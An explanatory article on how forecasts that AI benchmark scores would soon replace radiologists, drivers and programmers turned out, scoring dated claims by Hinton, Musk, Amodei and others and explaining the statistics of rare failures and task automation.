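# Forecasts that AI benchmark results would soon replace human workers, and how they turned out

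## What a benchmark measures and what replacing a worker requires

Since the mid-2010s, AI systems have matched trained professionals on one standard test after another, such as reading X-rays, driving a course or passing an exam, and leading people in the field have concluded that the professionals would be unnecessary within a few years. The best-known example is from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". Whether such a forecast comes true depends on several things that a test score doesn't measure.

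The results behind these forecasts came from deep learning, a way of building software without writing rules for the task. Engineers start with a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. They feed in an example, such as a photograph labelled "leopard", compare the output with the label, and shift every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After millions of repetitions, the network can label photographs it was not trained on. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes a network with 60 million such numbers, trained to sort the 1.2 million photographs of the ImageNet contest into 1,000 classes. The right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 17 percent of test photographs, a considerably lower error rate than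 earlier systems had achieved. A variant won the 2012 contest by a wide margin.

The same method that learned to identify leopards in photographs would learn to identify diseases in chest X-rays or pedestrians in road scenes if trained on those instead, so any job that seemed to consist of looking at something and naming it began to look vulnerable to automation. Radiology seemed to fit that description best. The researcher Deena Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes it as a field of digital inputs, pattern recognition and clear benchmarks.

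### Scores and forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers, on which researchers score and compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some wider ability. For example, school word problems, marked by exact match with the right answer, represent multi-step mathematical reasoning. The paper's 29 reviewers examined 445 benchmarks for language models and found that fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks and only about a third included a comparison with people. A test can differ from the ability it represents in quite ordinary ways. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model will perform with harder numbers.

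A forecast about jobs that relies on a benchmark depends on whether the score predicts performance in deployment, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls predictive validity. Deployment means routine use on real cases, with real consequences, outside a study. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness, a shortfall they call an "evaluation gap".

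Many of the best-known forecasts come from people who build deep learning systems or lead organisations that do. A *capability forecast* is a prediction that a system will do a given task as well as people by some date. A *replacement forecast* is a prediction that a job will no longer need people by some date. The economist Joshua Gans, who was present when Hinton spoke in 2016, divides the remark in roughly this way. He treats the claim that AI would take over the diagnostic task as a prediction within Hinton's expertise, and the claim that hospitals should stop training radiologists as advice that depended on many matters outside it.

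GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10 percent of people taking the bar exam. Arvind Narayanan points out in slides for the World Bank that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and Sayash Kapoor argue that the result shows very little about the practice of law, because the exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to skills that are hard to measure with a standardised test.

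### The steps from a score to a job replaced

Suppose a system has matched experts on a benchmark. Six further things have to hold before the experts' jobs disappear.

The system has to do as well on ordinary cases in places that supplied none of its training data. The usual obstacle is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it meets in use. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a fracture detector that was trained on younger patients and raised many more false alarms on older ones. Distribution shift usually takes away only part of a system's benchmark performance. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) found that 70 of 86 algorithms did worse on outside data. Twenty-one of the 86 lost at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but just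 over half lost less than 0.05 or nothing at all.

Replacing a worker also requires that rare failures be tolerable, because real work includes many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. An average score also doesn't show whether a system's errors are predictable. Suppose two systems each succeed 90 percent of the time. The first always solves the same nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, so a supervisor can give that task to a person. The second has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any task, so someone has to check everything. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference by running each task five times, taking its success rate *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. The predictable system scores 1 and the unpredictable one 0.64. Across 15 models released between early 2024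 and mid-2026, they found that accuracy improved substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable without supervision.

The next obstacles, called integration limits, lie outside the model. They are workflow, law, liability, payment and the other tasks in a job. Workflow matters even when the system is dependable. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) is a theoretical paper on the order in which tasks occur.

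It argues that the gain from automating a step depends on whether the neighbouring steps can be automated with it. Four automatable steps in a row can run as one block, with a single handover to a person at the end. If the same four are scattered among human steps, each needs its own handover, which may cancel much of the saving. Firms can rearrange the work, but slowly. In a discussion that Lawfare published, Narayanan points to factories that had to change their layout and how they hired, paid and trained workers before they benefited from an earlier general-purpose technology, a process that took decades.

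Someone must also permit the system to work alone and accept liability when it makes a mistake. Regulators and insurers can each block deployment, and Mousa writes that insurers are cautious because a broken algorithm can harm many patients at once.

Replacing a worker also requires doing the job's other tasks. For office work, economists have tried to count the tasks that AI could speed up. The most cited attempt, a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, counts a task as "exposed" if a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), the paper found that 80 percent of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent have at least half. This estimate of capability leaves out whether firms adopt the tool. It also treats a job as a list of separate tasks, a weakness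 that Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged. The estimates can also vary widely with the model used. Lund and colleagues cite a replication that applied the same rubric with three newer models and got average exposures that diverged 3.6-fold.

Adding up exposed tasks is also misleading when the tasks depend on one another. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a job in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so doing one task badly spoils the whole job. Suppose a worker divides their time equally among three tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend 50 percent more time on each of the other two, and their combined contribution grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Total output then rises even if the machine works at only 45 percent of the worker's former quality, since 0.45 × 2.25 is slightly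 more than 1. The worker may well earn more as a result. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure indices overstate displacement in such jobs.

Automating the last task in a job saves the firm the whole wage, so firms have the most reason to pay for automation in jobs with few tasks left to automate. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truckers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, whose exposure scores are much higher.

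Finally, demand for the work must not grow enough to absorb the hours saved.

A forecaster who gives each of these six steps an 80 percent chance, and treats them as independent, gets a 26 percent chance of all six. The right figure is probably higher because the steps are not independent. For example, a system with fewer rare failures is also easier to license and insure. Even so, a forecaster can be nearly certain about the benchmark result and still seriously doubt that the system will replace the worker.

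### A worked example

Employers can cut staff long before a job disappears, and the size of the cut depends on task shares and demand. Take an invented employer with 100 staff who each work 40 hours a week, 4,000 hours in all. One task fills 36 percent of the job, or 1,440 hours. That is about the share of time that hospital radiologists in Vancouver spent interpreting images, according to Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day*. A new tool saves 80 percent of the time on the task, which now takes 288 hours. The fraction of all hours freed is

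0.80 × 0.36 = 0.288,

or about 29 percent. The same output now needs 71 people. Even a perfect tool, which cut the time for the task to zero, would free no more than 36 percent.

Now let demand grow, and assume that every task in the job grows with it:

| Growth in demand | Hours needed per week | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,848 | 71 |
| 20 percent | 3,418 | 85 |
| 40 percent | 3,987 | 100 |
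| 60 percent | 4,557 | 114 |

A tool that frees a fraction *f* of the hours leaves employment unchanged if demand grows by *f*/(1 − *f*), which here is 0.288/0.712, or 40 percent. Over ten years that is about 3.5 percent a year, which a growing field might manage. Over two years it is more than 18 percent a year, and few fields grow that fast. The same tool could therefore cause layoffs or have no visible effect on employment figures, depending on how fast it spreads.

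Some of the growth can come from the tool itself, because cheaper work attracts more customers. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand. According to Imas, firms hire when the elasticity is above 1, because purchases then rise more than proportionally as the price falls, and they cut staff when it is below 1. Suppose labour is the invented employer's only cost and the whole saving goes into lower prices. There would then be work for 84 people at a constant elasticity of 0.5, and for 119 at 1.5.

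The result of such a calculation depends heavily on the task's share of working time. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Langlotz (2025) averages two observational studies and estimates that radiologists spend 66.7 percent of their time performing and interpreting imaging studies. At that share, the invented tool would free 53 percent of their hours, and demand would have to more than double to offset the savings. Langlotz assumes smaller savings, spread over many tools, and bases some of them on published evidence and many on his own judgement. He projects that AI will reduce radiologists' hours by 33 percent within five years, with a range of 14 to 49 percent, but expects growth in imaging to more than offset the reduction.

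That last claim looks slightly too strong for his central case. Offsetting a 33 percent saving takes 49 percent growth in five years. Langlotz cites a near doubling of cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, over the past decade, or roughly 41 percent every five years. Growth at that pace would offset most of the saving but not quite all of it. However, he regards his projection as the upper end of what is likely, because not every hospital will adopt every tool, and his conclusion holds if adoption is less complete.

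### What each kind of evidence can test

Employment figures are the most direct test of a forecast that AI will replace workers, but a poor test of a forecast about what AI can do, because headcount can stay steady even when a tool saves 29 percent of everyone's hours. Other evidence is needed to test the earlier steps between benchmark results and replacement, and each kind misses something.

| Evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
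|---|---|---|
| Insiders' dated statements | The exact claim and its deadline | Why the forecast succeeded or failed |
| Statistics of rare failures | How much testing it takes to show that a failure rate is low enough | Whether a particular system reaches that rate |
| Tests against experts | Capability on chosen cases, including cases from new places | Workflow, liability and the job's other tasks |
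| Clinical trials | Results for patients when clinics use the system | Results in clinics unlike those in the trial |
| Employment and pay data | Whether employers still need people | Which step held replacement back |
| Road records | Failures of driverless cars in deployment | Safety on roads and in weather outside the record |
| Workplace experiments | Time saved and quality of work on real tasks | Demand and headcount across an industry |
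| Studies of forecasters | Whether experts' forecasts tend to err in one direction | Whether a particular current forecast is wrong |

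## The forecasts on record and how each came out

The famous forecasts about AI and jobs are hard to score because people have misquoted several of them, and few forecasters said what would make their forecast correct.

A forecast is *true* if the event happened by the deadline and *late* if it happened afterwards. It is *false* if the deadline has passed and the event had not happened by early December 2026, so a false forecast could later become a late one. It is *unresolved* if the deadline is still ahead, and *too vague* if it has no deadline or no threshold that two fair readers would agree on. Capability and replacement forecasts get separate verdicts.

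### Hinton on radiologists

Hinton made his remark on 27 October 2016 at a conference on machine learning and business, held by the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab at the Rotman School of Management in Toronto. He shared the stage with Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning; Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error; and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a former student of Hinton's who had just joined Apple. The investor Steve Jurvetson moderated and asked each of the four what would come next in research.

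Fischer and Chamoff (2017), in *AI*, transcribe part of a surviving video of the panel. Hinton compares a radiologist to the cartoon coyote who is "already over the edge of the cliff" and hasn't looked down. He says that people should stop training radiologists now and that it is "completely obvious that within five years" deep learning will do "a lot better than radiologists". A radiology resident's essay in The New Republic also quotes his hedge, which many retellings omit: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

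In the sentence with the dates, Hinton forecast what AI would be able to do. His reason was that a system could get far more experience than any radiologist by training on more images. He named no test, so whether he was right depends on how much of a radiologist's work "better" covers. Systems beat radiologists on benchmarks, as Mousa reports, but most of them look for a single condition in a single type of image. According to the passages of Mousa's essay that Gans quotes, a radiologist who wanted AI help with even a small part of a day's cases would need dozens of them. The forecast came true for some narrow tasks but was false for reading scans in general, both at five years and at the ten-year mark on 27 October 2026.

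An American radiologist trains for another six or seven years after medical school, so someone who started in 2016 would have begun work in 2022 or 2023, after Hinton's five years but before his ten. His advice to stop training radiologists therefore assumed either the shorter horizon or that three or four working years weren't worth the training. It also assumed that hospitals with better software would need fewer radiologists. In fact, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10 percent in a decade and that employers are short of them. By a rough calculation, following the advice would have left about 11 percent fewer radiologists now than in 2016, if 3 percent retire each year and the people already in training had kept the numbers level until 2022.

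Hinton's comparison to the cartoon coyote, which always falls, is the closest he came on the video to saying that the jobs would vanish. But it has no date and is too vague to score.

Much of the later argument about whether Hinton was wrong is about which version of his remark to judge. Synced's *Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference* (2017), an attendee's summary, describes the remark as a joke he often made, in which he told students to avoid radiology because the jobs would be gone in five years. That would be a forecast of replacement by a set date, and a false one, but the summary is a paraphrase, and its writer invited readers to correct any mistakes. Fischer and Chamoff make the same change in their opening sentence, which has AI about to replace radiologists within five years. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* criticizes the New York Times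 for treating the remark as a failed prediction of replacement. That objection is fair for the sentence about five years but less so for the whole remark, because there is little point in telling people to stop training radiologists unless the jobs are going.

Hinton has also changed how he words the forecast. In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), an interview transcript from June, he restates it as a prediction that radiologists would no longer be reading scans after about five years, and calls it a bad prediction. This version is about a task, reading scans, and it is also false, because radiologists still do that for a living.

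Hinton's remark was deliberate. *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) quotes him repeating the coyote comparison and the estimate of five years, possibly ten, and adding that he had said this at a hospital, where it "did not go down too well". In the 2026 interview he said the remark was just a lecture at a hospital and that he hadn't thought of it as a public statement. He may well have given such a lecture, but the video shows a public conference.

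Nobody on stage objected. Gans, who was in the audience, recalls no pushback, and Sutton can be seen nodding in the video, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Bengio did joke that "Serious scientists don't give timeline", but according to Synced, he was responding to a question put to Salakhutdinov about when people would be able to converse naturally with machines. The silence is weak evidence of agreement, because the panel was about research. Jurvetson's (2016) notes from the same day, *Deep Thinkers on Deep Learning*, don't mention radiologists, so he evidently didn't think the remark was the main news.

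Some doctors made similar predictions in 2016. That September, an article in a radiology journal called machine learning an "ultimate threat" to the specialty, according to *Not So Elementary* (2016), a Radiological Society of North America report from its annual meeting. The oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and a colleague predicted in the New England Journal of Medicine that machine learning would displace much of the work of radiologists and pathologists. They gave no date for this, and their prediction has been mocked far less than Hinton's.

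The New Republic reports that Hinton made a new forecast in 2023: he expected deep learning to match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, that is, between 2033 and 2038.

### A decade of dates for driverless cars

Forecasts about driving often leave out where the car will drive. A driverless car's *operational design domain* is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather that engineers design it for. The industry's scale of automation depends on this domain. A Level 2 car assists a driver, who must watch the road at all times. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but may prompt a person to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver as long as it stays inside its domain, and a Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere at any time. The same forecast can therefore be true of Level 4 cars and false of Level 5 cars.

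On 25 September 2012, at Google's headquarters, the governor of California signed a law on testing driverless cars. Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted there that the cars would be commercially available within a decade, according to *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, an Associated Press report (Chea, 2012). The local newspaper, Mountain View Voice (2012), quoted him as saying the same day that people could "count on one hand the number of years" before they would be able to experience driverless cars. He also said that many Google employees would try the cars in the next year and the public several years later.

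Employees did get the cars in 2013. The public had to wait until October 2020, when Google's sister company Waymo became the first to offer a driverless service to anyone who wanted a ride (Rinehart, 2024, *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*). The one-hand forecast was about three years late. The ten-year forecast came true two years early if a taxi service in part of one metropolitan area counts as commercial availability, but it was false if Brin meant cars for sale.

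People remember a line from the end of *How a driverless car sees the road*, a 2015 TED talk by Chris Urmson, who then led Google's driverless car project, but he hedged just before it. On how soon the cars would arrive, he said "it's hard to say because it's a really complicated problem". He then showed a picture of his sons and said that the elder, aged 11, would be able to get a driving licence in four and a half years, adding, "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen."

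Strictly speaking, that was a goal with a deadline of late 2019, and the team missed it. Urmson knew how hard the problem was. Earlier in the talk, he estimated that American drivers make a mistake that leads to an accident about once in 100,000 miles, while a self-driving system makes about 1,000 decisions per mile. To match human drivers, the system could therefore make only about one serious error in every 100 million decisions. By 2019, he was saying that driverless cars would spread slowly over the next 30 to 50 years, according to The Ringer.

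Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, has given more dates than anyone. The Ringer, Rinehart and CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* record these among others:

| Said in | Claim | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Tesla will be making self-driving cars | 2016 | Late by nine years or more |
| 2015 | Teslas will have "complete autonomy" | 2017 | False |
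| January 2016 | Owners will summon a car from across the country, and it will charge itself on the way | 2018 | False |
| 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Late at best: a coast-to-coast trip about nine years later, with people doing the charging |
| 2017 | People will be able to sleep safely in their self-driving Teslas | About 2019 | False |
| April 2019 | A million Teslas will be so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention" | 2020 | False |
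| 2019 | Tesla will make a car with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Late: such cars joined its taxi fleet in 2026 |
| July 2025 | Driverless taxis will reach half the US population | End of 2025 | False |

The software Tesla sells to car owners is still Level 2, which means the driver must supervise it, so the forecasts about sleeping and paying attention are false. Tesla's taxis now run unsupervised, but as of November 2026 only in certain cities in Texas and Florida. Even the two states' entire populations make up only about a sixth of the US total.

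Musk often says "probably", so some misses are to be expected. If the word means a 60 percent chance and the eight forecasts were independent, the chance of missing every deadline would be 0.4 to the eighth power, or about 1 in 1,500. But the forecasts all depended on the same company's progress with the same problem, so the eight misses count for much less than eight independent mistakes would. Musk's failure to allow much more time as the deadlines passed is more revealing. He put the event three years away in 2013, about two years away in 2017, and less than six months away in 2025.

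John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote in 2016 that fully autonomous cars would provide the majority of its rides "within five years", according to Gizmodo Australia. Such cars would replace Lyft's drivers. By the spring of 2019, Lyft had given 40,000 rides in self-driving cars, all with a person in the front seat as a safeguard, while its drivers were giving more than half a billion rides a year. When it prepared to sell shares that March, Lyft told investors to expect the majority by 2029. Zimmer had also said that driverless cars would "all but end" private car ownership in major cities by 2025, which did not happen.

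Travis Kalanick, the chief executive of Lyft's larger rival Uber, said in August 2016 that driverless cars on Uber's service were "a years thing, not a decade thing". The forecast was so vague that a handful of cars in one city nine years later would satisfy it.

The carmakers' dates are easier to score, because they were production plans. According to Rinehart, General Motors said it would mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2019, and Ford said it would do so by 2021. Neither company did so. Wang Jing, a senior executive at the Chinese internet company Baidu, announced in 2015 that it would offer self-driving cars to Chinese consumers by 2020. By 2021 Baidu was testing Level 4 taxis in limited areas, but consumers couldn't buy them, so his forecast was also false. Ford's chief executive conceded in 2019 that the industry had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles".

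These production dates are worth scoring, though some would dismiss them all as marketing. A production date is a more definite commitment than a researcher's aside, and the company that gives it controls the budget, staff and factory. If companies with that much control missed their own dates by years, outsiders had even less reason to trust the schedule.

### Office and software work

The forecasts about language models are newer, so fewer have reached their deadlines. In mid-2023, Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, said that there would be no programmers in five years, which puts the deadline for his forecast in 2028.

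Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a January 2025 blog post that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. An agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. Companies did put agents to work in 2025, especially in programming. But almost no outcome could have proved the forecast wrong, because Altman wrote "may" and didn't say how large a change in output would be material or how many companies had to see one.

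In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He said programmers would, for a while, still have to specify what the software should do. He was therefore forecasting AI's capability, not job losses among programmers within the year.

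He didn't say whose code he meant, and the verdict depends heavily on that. Xia reports in *AI‐assisted automation will reduce the need for medical physics trainees* that AI tools were writing roughly 20 to 30 percent of the code in Microsoft's repositories in 2025, and that later reports put the share of Google's new code at 75 percent. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a repository also contains old code written by people. Even so, a forecast about all code was false at six months if a company of Microsoft's size was at 30 percent, and "essentially all" was false at twelve. The 90 percent forecast came closer for new code at the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of it, but even Google's later figure falls short.

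In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. The five years end in May 2030. The unemployment forecast can be checked against the government's monthly figures, but no official statistic counts "entry-level white-collar jobs", so people will probably still be arguing about that part in 2030. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amodei has more recently argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work.

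In the June 2026 interview, Hinton made a new forecast that AI would replace everyone who answers calls at call centres, reasoning that companies wouldn't buy more of that service just because it got cheaper. Unlike in 2016, he took demand into account and gave no date.

### Amodei and White on radiology

By then radiology had become the standard example in arguments about AI and jobs, and people in AI were citing it on both sides. Amodei brought it up on a podcast with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, posted on 22 February 2026, when asked whether AI would take over managing customer relationships. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO’s recent comments about the specialty*, he said AI had become better than radiologists at reading scans, but there were no fewer radiologists because they now walk patients through the results. He said that "the most highly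 technical part of the job has gone away" but that some demand for the human skill remained.

Ben White, a neuroradiologist in Dallas, replied on his blog on 6 March. He was surprised by the "straight-faced use of the past tense for something that simply has not happened". He wrote that the most technical part of the job hadn't meaningfully changed for radiologists in 2026. Another radiologist, Maxim Saksonov, said that AI had so far added a layer to an already complicated workflow without reducing the work.

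Amodei was right that there are no fewer radiologists, but White is right that the technical part of their job has not gone away. US radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final one. Some radiologists who joined the argument attributed Amodei's remark to fundraising, which is possible, though he was telling the story to show that jobs can outlast the automation of their hardest task. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar point in 2026 when he said that people who predict the end of radiology confuse reading scans with the whole job. Amodei's version is misleading because it implies that Hinton was wrong only about employment, when his technical timetable also failed.

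### The forecasts that people forget

The famous cases can make insiders look like worse forecasters than they are, because a forecast becomes famous largely by failing. If insiders make 100 dated forecasts and 40 fail, and writers revisit half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, readers will see 20 failures and 6 successes. They will conclude that insiders are wrong 77 percent of the time rather than 40 percent. Writers were likely to revisit Hinton's remark because he was famous, mentioned a cartoon animal, set a short deadline and was recorded on video.

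Careful forecasts from the same years are easy to find. Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, told the CES trade show in January 2017 that nobody in the car or computer industries was close to a Level 5 car, and he was right. Few people quote his warning, but retrospectives still quote Toyota's promise, reported by Rinehart, of self-driving cars by 2020. Honda expected in 2017 to have a Level 3 car on the market by 2020 and was three months late. Gizmodo Australia, which collected the industry's missed dates in 2021, also quotes a 2017 report by the consultancy McKinsey. McKinsey expected Level 4 cars to appear within five years, restricted to particular areas, and warned that validating them might take years because engineers would have to expose them to so many uncommon situations. It was right about the date, the restriction and the reason for the restriction.

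The best comparison in radiology is the debate that RSNA reported, held between two radiologists five weeks after Hinton spoke. Both discussed what the software would have to produce in a working day. Bradley Erickson of the Mayo Clinic, who argued for AI, thought that deep learning would probably be able to write reports on mammograms and chest X-rays in five years and on most diagnostic imaging in 15 to 20. His opponent, Eliot Siegel of the University of Maryland, predicted that there would be more radiologists in 20 years. Siegel's forecast has ten years left and is on course. Erickson's longer forecast is also still open, and his five-year forecast is hard to score because the report of the debate doesn't specify how good the software's reports had to be. Even Erickson allowed three to four times as long as Hinton's five years for most diagnostic imaging.

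Gans also deserves some credit. He found Hinton's argument compelling when he heard it, but he and his co-authors then looked into what radiologists do while writing their book *Prediction Machines*. They listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, such as choosing which image to take and overriding the machine when they have information it lacks.

Sceptics also get forecasts wrong, and their mistakes are even less well known. In 2019 Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, correctly told The Ringer that Tesla would not be fully autonomous in 2020 or for several years after. He also thought the average American wouldn't be able to summon a driverless car until the late 2020s at the earliest. By 2024 anyone in San Francisco could. Whether that refutes him depends on what "the average American" means, but he clearly hadn't expected a whole city to have the service so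 soon.

Vague forecasts also bias the sample. Kalanick and Altman can't appear on anyone's list of failures, because nothing that happened could have proved them wrong, while Zimmer, who named a share and a year, appears on most of them. Precise forecasts are therefore more likely to be listed as failures. We can use such a list to check whether Zimmer was wrong, but not to estimate how often insiders are wrong. For that we would need a set of forecasts that somebody recorded before the results came in.

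### The scores

| Claim | Kind | Horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning will do a lot better than radiologists | Capability | 2021, perhaps 2026 | True for some single findings on benchmarks; false for reading scans in general |
| Hinton, 2016: radiologists are over the cliff | Replacement | None | Too vague |
| Hinton, 2016, in Synced's paraphrase: the jobs will be gone | Replacement | 2021 | False |
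| Hinton, 2023: deep learning will match radiologists | Capability | 2033 to 2038 | Unresolved |
| Erickson, 2016: AI will write reports on most diagnostic imaging | Capability | 2031 to 2036 | Unresolved |
| Siegel, 2016: there will be more radiologists | Replacement (against) | 2036 | Unresolved, on course |
| Brin, 2012: driverless cars commercially available | Capability | 2022 | True, as a taxi service in a small area |
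| Brin, 2012: people able to experience them | Capability | 2017 | Late, by about three years |
| Urmson, 2015: his son won't need a licence | Capability | Late 2019 | False |
| Musk, 2015: complete autonomy | Capability | 2017 | False |
| Musk, 2025: driverless taxis for half the US population | Capability | End of 2025 | False |
| Baidu, 2015: self-driving cars for consumers | Capability | 2020 | False |
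| General Motors: mass-produced cars without steering wheels | Capability | 2019 | False |
| Ford: the same | Capability | 2021 | False |
| Honda, 2017: a Level 3 car on sale | Capability | 2020 | Late, by three months |
| McKinsey, 2017: Level 4 cars in restricted areas | Capability | 2022 | True |
| Zimmer, 2016: most Lyft rides driverless | Replacement | 2021 | False |
| Lyft, 2019: the same | Replacement | 2029 | Unresolved |
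| Kalanick, 2016: "a years thing" | Replacement | Under a decade | Too vague |
| Mostaque, 2023: no programmers | Replacement | 2028 | Unresolved |
| Altman, 2025: agents join the workforce and change output | Capability | End of 2025 | Too vague |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90 percent of code | Capability | September 2025 | False for all code; closer for new code at leading AI companies |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes essentially all code | Capability | March 2026 | False |
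| Amodei, 2025: half of entry-level office jobs gone | Replacement | 2030 | Unresolved |
| Hinton, 2026: AI replaces call-centre staff | Replacement | None | Too vague |

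## How much testing it takes to rule out rare failures

One perfect drive in a driverless car is weak evidence about failures that happen once in a million miles, and so is a high average score on a benchmark. Insiders who gave early dates for driverless cars had often watched the cars drive well. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that an early Waymo car had given him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014, and that he had thought then that the technology was very close.

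An average error rate counts every mistake equally, even when some do far more harm than others. Suppose two systems each read 10,000 brain scans. The first makes 100 mistakes, all false alarms that each cost $50 in a doctor's time. The second makes only ten, but each is a missed haemorrhage that costs $100,000 in harm and compensation. The second system is more accurate (99.9 percent versus 99 percent), but its mistakes cost $1 million, compared with $5,000 for the first. A benchmark may also contain no example of the dangerous case. A situation that occurs once in 10,000 cases has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 cases.

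### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

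*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure let us be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. If each mile counts as a trial, a flawless 30-mile demonstration drive shows only that the car probably fails less than once every ten miles.

Failures during the test raise the bound. It is about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two.

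The rule also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Strictly, a software update restarts the count, because it can introduce new faults. Similarly, a self-driving car's clean record in Phoenix, where it rarely snows, is no evidence of how safely the car drives in snow.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers travelled nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a company would need

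3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars that averaged 25 miles an hour, day and night, would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take about 12.5 years.

Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015 without a death. By the rule of three, that record put their death rate below 231 per 100 million miles. The cars could therefore have been anywhere from perfectly safe to 200 times as deadly as human drivers.

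A car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test. It would cause 1.5 deaths on average in 275 million miles, and would have only a 22 percent chance of causing none. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far cars would have to drive if some deaths occurred. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that a death rate is 20 percent below the human one, a company would need about 11 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars about 500 years.

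The time needed to drive the 275 million miles depends heavily on the number of cars. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks. Waymo (2026), which has the largest US driverless fleet, reported in March that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver. At that pace, 275 million miles take about 16 months. Waymo's safety page lists a total of 271.3 million miles by the end of June, so the fleet must have passed RAND's figure in July.

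Passing the figure doesn't complete the test. The rule of three applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo's page counts deaths together with serious injuries. The total also combines miles driven by successive versions of the software. And the death rate of 1.09 covers all vehicles on all American roads. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. If people driving on those roads have a lower death rate than the national one, Waymo needs more miles to show that its cars match it.

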